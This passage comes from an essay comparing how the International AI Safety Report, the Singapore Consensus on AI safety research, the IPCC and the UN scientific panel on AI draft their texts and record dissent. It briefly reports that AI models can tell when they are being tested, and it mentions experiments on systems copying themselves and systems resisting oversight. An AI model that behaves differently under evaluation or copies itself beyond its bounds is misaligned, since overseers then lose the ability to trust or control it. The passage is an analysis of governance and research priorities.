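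The word "including" introduces the 2026 list, so a missing name alone would not prove that a country had left. But Bengio's website confirms the number, with 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominating a representative.

A casual reader would probably miss the drop from 30 countries to 29. Earlier editions counted countries and international bodies separately, as in "30 countries" plus the EU and the UN. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate because 29 countries and three organisations make 32. Under the old way of counting, the drop would have been visible on the first pages.

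The contributor lists include an explanation for at least one other change. The January 2025 list notes that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before she took up a role at Meta. The lists have no such note about the United States.

Bengio has said that the US government commented on drafts and then declined to sign. His is the only public account from either side. He said in an interview that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce did not respond to a press enquiry about the decision. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January, which gives some support to the idea that it was retreating from international bodies in general.

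Nine of the 32 senior advisers in the January 2025 edition are also missing from the 2026 list, but their absence alone reveals little. They may have been too busy, changed jobs, not been invited back or disliked the report's direction. By Bengio's account, the United States' absence did reflect a decision about this text, whatever the motive.

The decision was a much stronger gesture than Seoighe's note, but readers can learn less about the report from it. His objections to the tone and scope of the interim version are public, while people outside the process can't know which sentences of the 2026 edition the US government disliked, if any, or whether American officials requested some of the text.

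## The Singapore Consensus: expert drafts revised by conference participants

The Singapore Consensus doesn't need any government's backing, so a country can't show dissent by withholding its name, as the United States could with the International AI Safety Report, which lists the countries behind it. A small group writes a draft, and researchers, company staff and officials comment on it as individuals. The writers then publish what they judge to be broadly agreed. Neither edition prints objections, so readers can only guess from the wording what participants disputed.

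### The 2025 edition

The first draft came from an Expert Planning Committee of eight academics: Dawn Song, Xue Lan, Luke Ong, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio. They worked at universities in the United States, China and Singapore, and at Mila in Canada.

The committee assembled a consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The 2025 Singapore Consensus names 13 of these, including three by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and two by British and American government institutes. These sources largely determined what the participants would discuss, since someone had to raise any topic missing from them. The three companies also sent staff to the meeting, so they could influence both the draft and its revision.

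The organisers sent the draft to all participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the text went through several rounds of revision in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting. The five writing coordinators were Tegmark, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and two officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency that regulates the digital sector.

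The Singapore Consensus came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. Some of the rounds may have taken place before the meeting, but the coordinators had little time to settle any argument still going on when the participants went home. The quickest ways to deal with such an argument would have been to make the disputed sentence vaguer or to cut it.

### The 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The new edition came out in July.

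The committee, now called the Steering Committee, kept its eight members and gained six. Two of the new members, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, lead research institutes in Shanghai. The others are Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Brian Tse of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. The AI industry and the host government now had seats on a committee that had consisted entirely of academics.

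Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI were the lead writers. Four more people coordinated the writing. Two of them were from IMDA, as were four of the seven members of the secretariat.

The committee's role seems to have changed too. In 2025 it designed the consultation draft. Casper and Mindermann say the 2026 text updated the first edition and went to the committee and the participants for comment, so the writers probably drafted it and the committee reviewed it alongside everyone else. Neither edition names a Chair or explains who settles disagreements over wording. IMDA officials had regular contact with the text through their part in the writing and the secretariat, but whether they could overrule anyone is unknown.

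The 2026 writers started from an existing text, so passages that nobody challenged could stay. Both editions, for example, use Boeing and Airbus as a comparison for AI companies that share safety research, and a robotic lawnmower as an example of a machine that is autonomous without being intelligent. A passage that stayed may have had firm support in 2026, or it may have attracted no comments.

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus names about 110 people and the 2026 edition about 120, but only about three dozen appear in both. Neither list includes anyone from the US federal government, although American universities and companies are well represented. People take part as individuals, so a researcher in Berkeley and one in Shanghai can agree on an agenda without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to do so.

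The 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. It used the same mixture of written comments and discussion, and added outside reviewers. It also looked for principles that several companies or regulators had adopted independently, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Readers can check this kind of agreement by looking up the cited policies, but they have no comparable way to check the main report's claims of agreement among participants.

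### What happens to an objection

The 2025 Singapore Consensus states that it was designed to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and Casper and Mindermann describe the 2026 edition in almost the same words. The organisers describe the aim on the conference website as "substantial consensus". None of these sources sets a threshold for "broad" or "substantial", and there was apparently no vote.

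Suppose a participant thinks that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is a poor use of research money. She can say so in writing or at the meeting. The writers may then cut the topic, broaden the heading to include the methods she prefers, add a caveat, or decide that hers is a minority view and leave the passage unchanged. In each case, the published text is presented as the view of the whole group, and she is still listed as a contributor.

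The Singapore Consensus became more sceptical of interpretability between its 2025 and 2026 versions. The 2025 version described interpretability techniques as "uniquely" allowing researchers to assess a model's internal cognition, while the 2026 version says it is unclear how much unique practical value they offer. A participant may have objected to the earlier wording, or the writers may have changed their minds.

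The 2025 edition is largely a list of topics, which is much easier to agree on than a ranking. An extra topic adds one more paragraph, and a researcher who cares mainly about testing can accept a paragraph on something else. The document's main restriction is that it excludes research on AI policy, where participants from rival companies and countries would have had more to argue about.

The 2026 edition is more selective. Its executive summary identifies three groups of research priorities as critical: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. A separate note for policymakers sets out the most urgent research in seven areas, from cyberattacks to child safety. This selectivity creates more room for disagreement. Casper and Mindermann concede that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research, but they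 don't name the contributors or the topics. This is a large concession for a document about priorities, and it appears only in the conclusion.

Both editions carry a disclaimer that contributors' views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. This protects OpenAI or a ministry from being held to what an employee has accepted, but it doesn't show whether the employee accepted it. The International AI Safety Report's disclaimer also covers individual contributors. The 2025 Singapore edition includes no statement that contributors might disagree with the text, so a literal reader could conclude that all 110 or so endorsed it. However, it describes them only as participants who contributed to the process, and neither edition mentions a step at which they approved the final version.

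The writers avoided another source of conflict by not trying to settle definitions. Researchers use terms such as "alignment" and "artificial general intelligence" in incompatible ways, so the glossary in each edition specifies only how the document uses them. The 2025 writers add that they do not claim their definitions are better than others. A participant who dislikes the definition of general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) can still accept it, because doing so commits her to nothing outside the document.

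Casper and Mindermann present the Singapore Consensus as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. But in the conclusion of the 2026 edition they call for robust policies to complement technical work, argue that market incentives failed to prevent some foreseeable incidents, and warn that racing to develop powerful AI may harm the countries involved. Many researchers would agree. But the contributors also include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Huawei and ByteDance, and a reader cannot tell whether all the contributors discussed these statements as closely as the research topics.

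### The search for recorded dissent

Neither main report contains a minority statement, an annex of objections or a log of comments. By contrast, the interim International AI Safety Report attributed two complaints to Ciarán Seoighe by name.

The 2025 edition's section on loss of control reports that experts disagree about how likely it is, and quotes the January 2025 International AI Safety Report's description of the three camps. The writers used this disagreement to argue for better methods of assessing the risk.

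The concession about prioritisation in 2026 is the only passage in either main report that acknowledges disagreement among the contributors themselves. It does not describe the specific disagreements, so in effect it is a general disclaimer limited to prioritisation.

### What changed between the editions

The 2025 edition has three parts, on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes.

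| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph in the part on control | A part of its own, with three sections | Incidents of misuse and malfunction show that prevention is not enough |
| Models that anyone can download | A paragraph on resistance to tampering | A section of its own | These models are close behind the best closed ones and play a part in many misuse incidents |
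| AI agents | Scattered paragraphs | Three sections and the companion report | Rapid growth in their use, with reliability and security problems |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | A section of its own | No heading; some of the content is under system evaluations | None |
| Experts' disagreement about loss of control | A paragraph with a quotation | Absent | None |
| Corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down) | A paragraph | Absent | None |
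| Model organisms (AI systems built with a known fault to test safety methods) | A section of its own | Absent | None |

Each part of the 2026 edition opens with a summary of developments since the first conference and the research they call for, but the edition does not explain its removals. The treatment of model organisms is the most puzzling case, because the 2025 edition called this work important and cited a survey that found too little of it being done.

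Comparing only the headings of the 2025 and 2026 editions would overstate some of the changes, because some material was rearranged. The 2026 edition moved methods for tracking AI-generated content and computer hardware from the part on control to the part on resilience, which also gained new material, such as a section on institutions for AI agents. The main report no longer covers off-switches, but the companion report includes a principle that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

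### New evidence or an objection

The explanation for the resilience part is reasonable. For example, Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that AI-generated videos depicting child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. If prevention is failing on that scale, research on limiting the damage is more urgent.

However, a good reason for a change does not show who wanted it. A participant may have complained in 2025 that one paragraph on resilience was too little, and the writers may have agreed and then looked for evidence. The published explanation would be the same, and just as true. Other participants may have objected that the new part discusses redesigning markets and institutions for AI agents, which is close to the policy research that the document excludes.

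The removal of the metrology section is harder to interpret. In 2025, the writers complained that tests of AI systems lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that insurers' methods could miss risks that are hard to express in money. The 2026 edition keeps the concern about test quality but drops the discussion of insurers' methods. The writers may have wanted a shorter text or a plainer heading, or a participant may have argued that putting numbers on AI risk is premature. Nothing in the document favours one explanation over the others.

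Bengio and colleagues still described experts as divided on loss of control in February 2026, so the old survey of opinion was not dropped because the field had reached agreement. The new section covers experiments on abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself to another computer, and states that current systems are not capable enough to cause it. It also mentions "credible fears in the scientific community" that AI agents may soon spread online like an invasive species. The new experiments may have made the survey seem less useful. But the 2026 edition no longer tells readers that some experts find the scenario implausible, and a contributor who holds that view might well have wanted the passage kept.

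If a new passage relies on studies published since the last edition, new evidence may well explain the addition, though publication dates are only a partial test. For example, Casper and Mindermann warn that AI models can tell when someone is testing them, and they cite a 2026 evaluation by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well a Claude model was aligned.

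Other additions draw on older work. The 2026 edition warns against "safetywashing", or presenting research as safety work when it brings no net benefit to safety. The warning introduces the section on scalable oversight, the use of weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, because the same methods could help companies build systems that people cannot monitor. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, so the 2025 edition could have included it. A similar caution, that giving AI systems a plurality of values can distract from deeper inequalities of power, relies mostly on papers from 2020 to 2022.

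In these two cases, a change of opinion or of participants is a more likely explanation than a new discovery, but the writers may have read the papers late, or recent events may have made an old argument seem more important. The test works only for additions, since a deleted paragraph leaves no citations to check. A published table of changes with a reason for each would answer most of these questions without identifying anyone.

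### What the organisers say and the follow-up workshop

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, IMDA officials write that the 2025 edition reflects the "shared priorities" of over 100 experts from 11 countries. This is a stronger claim than the document's own description of itself as a synthesis of points of broad consensus. The post is not an independent assessment, because IMDA hosted the conference and two of its officials helped to write the document.

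The officials expect the document to evolve with changes in technology and feedback from governments, industry and civil society. They add that Southeast Asia has governance concerns beyond the research priorities, and that research should take regional needs into account. The 2026 edition acknowledges in its conclusion that its contributors came from only some parts of the world and drafted it in English.

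Feedback on the consensus has at least one organised channel, a discussion workshop in Singapore held by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub with IMDA's support. According to the invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, participants would discuss what was working, what was missing and what needed to change, and then identify what the next edition should emphasise. The organisers welcomed people who had never read the consensus, including ethicists and policy specialists, and the invitation lists 38 people as attending.

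The invitation is undated, but its question about what had changed "since 2025" suggests the workshop took place before the second conference. It could have influenced the new edition, since Concordia AI supplied a lead writer and a committee member in 2026 and people from the other two organisations were among the contributors. Casper and Mindermann do not mention the workshop in their account of the process, so it is unclear which of the changes, if any, began there.

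## The IPCC: government approval line by line

Government delegations can block a sentence in the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers. No state has this power over the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. The IPCC also publishes its earlier drafts and the written comments on them, so outsiders can follow much of the argument that comes before the delegations meet. The organisers of the two AI documents do not publish their drafts or comments.

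The "Panel" in the IPCC's name consists of governments, not scientists. They commission reports and agree on budgets in plenary sessions. Hundreds of volunteer researchers write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to limit it). Each group produces a volume with its own Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report then combines their findings.

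### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out the drafting process in Appendix A to its governing principles. Before anyone writes a report, experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and governments agree on the scope, outline and schedule in a plenary. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and each working group's elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors from these nominees and others. The bureau should aim for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

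Lead authors send a first draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment and at least six unless the plenary decides otherwise. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends a single set of comments, which several ministries may have prepared. Governments then comment in writing again on the revised summary.

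The three rounds take at least 22 weeks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had about seven months for all its drafting and reviewing.

By the IPCC's count, the 234 authors of its 2021 volume on physical science received 78,007 comments, more than 300 per author. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. These editors do not write or review that chapter.

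After governments accept a report, the IPCC posts the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses on its website. A reader who suspects that the authors ignored an inconvenient study can look for a comment that mentions it and read the reply. The drafts are confidential until then, so the public can't use this record to intervene while the authors are still writing.

### What authors must do with a minority view

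The authors must identify differing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. They also use a fixed vocabulary to state how strong the evidence is and how much agreement there is in the literature. These rules cover disagreement in the field, much as the UK government's 2024 principles do for the International AI Safety Report.

IPCC rules require lead authors to record in the report any view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that is "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". If significant differences of scientific opinion remain at the end, the review editors must make sure an annex describes them.

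Under the UK government's rules, only the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel could have an objection printed. The IPCC's test is whether a view is valid, regardless of whether an author, a reviewer or a government holds it. However, the lead authors are responsible for the text, so the people judging a minority view usually disagree with it. The review editors provide some protection against this, as does the published record, which a reviewer can use to show that the authors dismissed the point.

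### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Governments endorse different parts of an IPCC report to different degrees, and the IPCC's rules have a separate term for each.

| Level of endorsement | Text it applies to | What governments have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The full report of a working group, including its chapters | The text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view; they have not discussed it line by line |
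| Adoption | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, and the overview chapters of reports on how to measure emissions | The text, section by section |
| Approval | The Summary for Policymakers | The text, after detailed discussion of every line |

A single volume therefore contains two kinds of text. Government delegations have agreed to the sentences in the Summary for Policymakers, but the chapters are in their authors' words. The volume's cover should describe the full report as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

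The working group that approves a summary is open to all governments. The full plenary must still accept the summary before it becomes an IPCC report, but it cannot change the wording. It can only note substantial disagreements.

The summary has to be consistent with the facts in the chapters, which limits what delegations can put in it. But authors also revise the chapters before publication where changes to the approved summary require it, according to *IPCC Process*, a web page about the making of a special report on extreme events. Appendix A limits these revisions to minor editing and what is needed for consistency, and requires the authors to list them in writing for the plenary.

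### What happens in an approval session

The two co-chairs of a working group are responsible for the draft summary. Delegations discuss it sentence by sentence. When they get stuck, a few of them usually leave the main room to look for wording that everyone can accept, either in an informal group called a huddle or a more formal one called a contact group. Indian officials consider huddles so important that they oppose making online participation the norm.

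The authors attend as advisers and have no vote. Under Appendix A, the coordinating lead authors, who are in charge of whole chapters, should be consulted to ensure that the summary is fully consistent with the main report. If a delegate wants to change "will" to "may" and the chapter gives no reason for doubt, the authors can object that the new wording misstates the chapter, and the rules support that objection.

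The consistency rule helps authors keep false statements out of the summary, but it helps them much less when a delegate wants to delete a true one. Deleting a sentence doesn't make the summary contradict the chapters, so the authors can argue that the point is important but can't cite a rule that requires its inclusion.

Appendix A allows five to seven working days for the Synthesis Report, whose summary should be five to ten pages long. According to *IPCC report writing process* (Hicks and Ward, 2013), the Stockholm session on the physical science summary was to last four days, from 23 to 26 September 2013, and the IPCC was to publish the summary the next day. Sessions have since become longer. The session on the 2022 mitigation summary began on 21 March, overran its schedule and ended on 4 April.

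### The 2014 mitigation summary

The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an earlier volume on mitigation. The draft included figures that grouped countries by World Bank income category to show where emissions came from and how they had changed. The figures showed that much of the recent growth had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China.

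Grouping countries by income mattered because the 1992 climate treaty places most of its obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. Governments were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris the following year. Delegates from several developing countries objected to the income categories, which other governments could have used to argue that upper-middle-income countries should take on more of the burden. The delegations could not agree on any version of the figures, so they removed the figures and the related text from the summary. Both stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

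Some of the authors later debated the episode in the journal *Science*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the attempt to sort countries into more useful categories than the treaty's. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha pointed out that any presentation of such data has political implications, which makes it harder to describe the deletion simply as politics overriding science. Tables of emissions by income group, emissions per person and total emissions since 1850 are all accurate, but they would put different countries at the top, and no measurement can show which table belongs in a short summary.

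The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a coordinating lead author of the chapter behind it, wrote in an open letter to the co-chairs that delegates in the contact group would approve the section only if the authors removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, which came to almost three-quarters of the text. He did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, but he thought they had an unavoidable conflict of interest. Many of them also negotiated at the UN climate talks, and the section assessed research on agreements they had helped to write.

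Stavins also had an interest in the outcome, because he had helped write the text that the delegates cut. The basic facts are not in doubt, since anyone can compare the draft with the approved summary. But the comparison does not show why a passage was cut, and the written comments reveal little about changes that delegates first proposed at the meeting. Someone who read only the approved summary could easily have concluded that the authors had nothing to report about income groups.

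### When governments cannot agree

Principle 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, as last amended (IPCC, 2013), requires governments to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they judge that they cannot agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded".

Governments record scientific, technical and socio-economic differences in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure in the report of the session. A government's doubts about an estimate of future sea level would therefore appear in the assessment, while a complaint that the authors were interfering in treaty negotiations would appear in the session report. The 2014 dispute over income groups could have gone in either place, because one side saw the groups as a way of presenting data and the other saw them as a political claim. The rule only requires governments to place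 each difference "as appropriate in the context".

Purely procedural questions follow the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that hosts the IPCC.

Taken literally, Principle 10 allows governments to approve a report despite an objection, as long as they explain the objection and record it on request. Some governments do not accept this reading. In March 2026 the IPCC collected proposals from 19 delegations for a review of its rules (IPCC, 2026). India's delegation wrote that without consensus "there can be no approval and no report". Saudi Arabia's delegation saw no gap in the procedure and thought an item should not move forward until everyone agreed. The British delegation wanted to formalise voting, but only on procedural questions.

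If India's reading prevails, a dissenting government can veto a sentence, so it has little use for Principle 10, which would let the sentence stand with a footnote recording the objection. This may be why it is hard to find a published case of a government using the rule against a summary. The IPCC has the most explicit rule on recorded dissent of any body compared here, but its delegates have a strong reason to settle for vaguer wording.

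In October 2018 the United States joined other governments in accepting the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the State Department then said that acceptance did not imply endorsement of the report's findings. The report did not record this dissent, although it was public and attributed.

The IPCC has two smaller provisions for recording disagreement. Its technical papers, which reuse material from earlier reports, go through government review but not approval. If a government expresses a differing view in the final review and the paper does not adequately reflect it, the IPCC's bureau can add a footnote. The other provision covers claimed errors in published reports. If reviewers agree that a report contains an error but cannot agree with its authors on the correction, the IPCC's Chair can sign a "Contested Erratum", which reports the claim and explains that the IPCC has not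 yet resolved it.

### The dispute over the session reports

Under Principle 10, session reports record differences over policy and procedure, but governments currently disagree about what these reports should contain. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) covers this disagreement in its detailed account of the plenary in Bangkok from 24 to 27 March 2026.

The draft reports of the three previous sessions did not name the speakers. The German and Belgian delegates complained that this made the reports less transparent, and the French delegate added that it was hard to understand what had happened without knowing each country's position. Panama's delegate wanted the reports to name the countries and give the number of speakers.

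The Saudi delegate opposed counting speakers, arguing that each member's view has equal weight, and suggested attributing statements only to a "developed" or "developing" country. India's delegate said that in a body that works by consensus, it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. These positions are reasonable if the minutes only need to give the outcome, but less so if they also need to record dissent, because "a developing country objected" could refer to well over 100 governments.

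The three reports are supposed to show where governments failed to reach consensus. The Chair, Jim Skea, proposed adopting at least the most recent one, which delegates considered the best. Germany's delegate opposed this, and without consensus Skea postponed all three to the next session.

Outsiders can learn which governments objected to what from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, published by an independent research institute. Its writers do not have to record an objection when a government asks them to, so the Bulletin is journalism, not the recorded dissent that Principle 10 describes.

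### The case for line-by-line approval

Approval makes it harder for a government to reject the text later. The Quaker United Nations Office, an observer at IPCC sessions, argues in *Friends World Committee for Consultation (FWCC) representation* (2025) that governments establish "a line of accountability" by discussing and adopting the summaries. Velasco and colleagues also credit the procedure with securing political support from all participating governments.

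If a government disputes in climate negotiations that human activity has warmed the planet, other governments can show that its delegation approved an IPCC sentence saying so. Governments were not asked to agree to the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so if a delegate disputes one of its findings, other governments cannot reply that his own government approved it.

Approval also seems to give the reports influence outside the negotiations. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a news report based on interviews with more than a dozen scientists, negotiators and observers, the assessments carry weight with governments because hundreds of experts write them and every member state approves them. Governments use them in planning, and international courts have cited them. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, from the Austrian news site news.at,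 reports that findings accepted by governments count as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

None of this separates the effect of approval from the effect of the authors' expertise. Courts might have cited the IPCC's reports just as often if only scientists had signed them. Governments also don't necessarily act on a text they have approved, and the State Department's 2018 statement shows that a government can distance itself from one within days. The United States has since left the IPCC. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure, since the country had been the IPCC's largest funder. Approval makes a text more awkward to disown, but the IPCC's rules do nothing more to hold governments to it.

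The IPCC can approve a summary without every member state taking part, because consensus requires only that nobody in the room sustains an objection. Absent governments are still credited with approving wording they didn't discuss. Representatives of 106 of the 195 members attended the Bangkok plenary, though it was not an approval session and attendance may be higher when a summary is on the agenda.

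### The case against

Velasco and colleagues object that line-by-line approval is slow, that it brings political negotiation into scientific summaries, and that governments may influence what the summaries emphasise or soften. The events of 2014 support all three objections, but they are weaker evidence about IPCC reports as a whole, because the material removed from the approved summary remained in the chapters. The income groups were still in the technical summary, though ministers rarely have time to read it.

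According to news.at, the tone of the IPCC's reports has become more alarming with each one since 1990, as models improved and many predictions came true earlier than expected. This shows that governments can accept worse news under line-by-line approval, but the summaries might have been even more alarming without it. Comparing the authors' final drafts with the approved texts over several reports would test this, and the IPCC publishes the material needed.

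An academic chapter on the *politics of approval* describes the approval session as the place where the political struggle is most visible, but traces governments' attempts to influence the text back to the election of the bureau and the approval of the outline. Governments can also influence the text by nominating authors and reviewing drafts. If the IPCC abolished line-by-line approval, governments would probably put more effort into these earlier stages, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

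Long sessions favour large delegations. A delegation of a dozen can have someone in every huddle and relieve those who have been up all night, which a small island state with two delegates cannot do. Türkiye noted in its 2026 submission that long sessions force small delegations to leave early, and asked for time limits on speeches. Algeria's delegate in Bangkok wanted bigger delegations for developing countries at approval sessions. The last objectors to a sentence may therefore be the delegations that were able to stay.

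Delay is now the most serious problem. Governments have failed since January 2024 to agree on publication dates for the main volumes of the next assessment. Most of those who want early dates hope to have the reports before governments review their progress under the Paris Agreement in late 2028. At the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa, eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, supported publishing two of the three volumes in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The plenary was the sixth failed attempt to settle the dates. It ran past its scheduled end, some delegates from smaller countries had to go home, and Skea suspended the meeting.

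Both sides have reasonable arguments. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says that a very quick process would not be inclusive, because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work. Small island states and the European Union reply that a report arriving after the 2028 review will be much less useful. Outside observers also suspect that some oil and coal producers want the delay for its own sake, and the consensus rule does not require governments to prove their motives.

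The resumed session ended in early December. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reported that governments had agreed on a budget for 2027 but had put off setting the dates until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

This deadlock comes from the IPCC's broader practice of deciding everything by consensus, including dates. Line-by-line approval did not cause it, since no government has yet seen any text from the new summaries. A body could in principle require consensus on the summary but set its schedule by majority vote, and the British proposal to vote on procedural questions is a step toward that arrangement. But a government that has lost a vote on the date may be less willing to compromise on the text.

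The debate is about whether a cautious sentence that every government has accepted is more useful than a sharper one that some can dismiss. The answer probably depends on the reader. Negotiators need common ground, so they benefit from a text that none of them can dispute. An official who wants to know the worst plausible outcome would do better to read the underlying chapters.

### The 2026 review of the rules

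Under Principle 16, governments must review the IPCC's principles at least every five years. The bureau prepared proposals in 2020, but governments postponed the discussion because they were meeting online during the pandemic, according to the minutes of a later committee meeting (IPCC, 2026). The subject finally reached the plenary in Bangkok.

Governments had substantially reformed the IPCC's procedures before. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed them at the IPCC's request. At a session in Kampala in November 2011, governments adopted changes, some of which concerned the approval sessions for summaries (IPCC, 2011).

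The bureau's list for 2026 had twelve topics, including the selection of authors, the role of review editors, conflicts of interest and the use of AI, but not line-by-line approval or Principle 10. Delegations raised the consensus rule themselves. India proposed the sentence "all decisions shall be taken only with consensus", and Saudi Arabia wanted this to apply to procedural decisions as well. Kenya suggested looking for ways to work more efficiently without giving up consensus. The Netherlands opposed broadening the requirement, and Sweden and Switzerland did not want to change the principles at all.

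Most speakers thought the rules were working well and wanted a short, limited review, but they could not agree on how to conduct it. Many delegations supported a task group that would work between sessions, so that governments could finish the review before the approval sessions began in 2027. India's and Saudi Arabia's delegates said it was too early to set one up and that the review should have no deadline. They also wanted every topic a member had raised to have the same standing as the bureau's twelve.

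On the last day, Skea presented a draft decision that described the principles as robust and as having worked well. Delegates from Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya opposed this language, although the German delegate pointed out that it reflected what speakers had said in the plenary. Colombia's delegate suggested declaring the review finished and returning to the subject in 2031, but the Saudi delegate answered that the review had only just begun.

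The final text, in the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), notes "the diversity of views expressed at the session" and commits governments to considering a review at future sessions, "as appropriate". It sets no date, creates no task group and omits the praise for the existing rules. Every delegation could accept it because it settles none of the points in dispute. The 2013 principles remain in force, including the rule that differing views should be recorded on request.

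## The UN scientific panel on AI and its 2026 preliminary report

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI settle the text of its publications among themselves, without approval from governments or the UN. The resolution that created the panel has no rule for handling disagreements among them. In their first report, published on 1 July 2026, the members describe their agreement as broad and set out competing views on only three subjects.

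### What the resolution fixed

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a country or an employer. They elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

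The panel's main task is to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military uses. The members may publish thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, where the members present the report.

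The resolution requires candidates to commit to drafting and reviewing but does not explain how either should work. It has no rule on adopting a text and does not mention consensus, minority views or government comments on drafts.

Tony Oweke offers one explanation in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while Global North countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke negotiated for one side, but the text of the resolution is consistent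 with his account.

At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel's Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs have to write and apply such rules themselves, which gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC's authors have. Its members could decide, without asking any government, whether to print minority statements.

### The council that Oxford researchers proposed

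Governments had considered a different structure. A draft resolution of March 2025 provided for a committee of 40 members elected by the General Assembly and another of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Members of both would have served in a personal capacity or as independent experts. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested replacing the larger committee with a council of 40 member states. The proposal is the fuller version of the Oxford plan for an Advisory Council that could amend the panel's report by a two-thirds vote.

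Under the proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and its wording would stand unless the council amended it with at least 27 of its 40 votes. Any single state could add a footnote dissenting from a sentence. The researchers compare these footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. Two further councils, for industry and civil society, could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

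Morse and colleagues recommended a norm that the report should include "all credible positions" on an issue, rather than giving the experts footnotes of their own. They expected this to help the experts agree on a single report and to show readers how uncertain the evidence was.

They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because the UN panel would have to report every year. The IPCC takes years over an assessment, and under a consensus rule a single state could hold up a text indefinitely, which would make annual reports impossible.

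The proposal would have made states' dissent visible without letting any single state block a sentence, but it would also have let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding. The IPCC requires its summaries to be consistent with the underlying chapters, and the Oxford paper sets no similar condition on amendments.

The resolution that the Assembly adopted in August has no council of states, so governments lost both the power to amend the panel's report and the option of adding dissenting footnotes. The resolution could have kept the footnotes without the power to amend. Under the 2024 rules of the International AI Safety Report, members of the Expert Advisory Panel could have a dissenting footnote but could not change the text.

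### The vote on the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its official record. Governments were divided only when appointing the panel's members.

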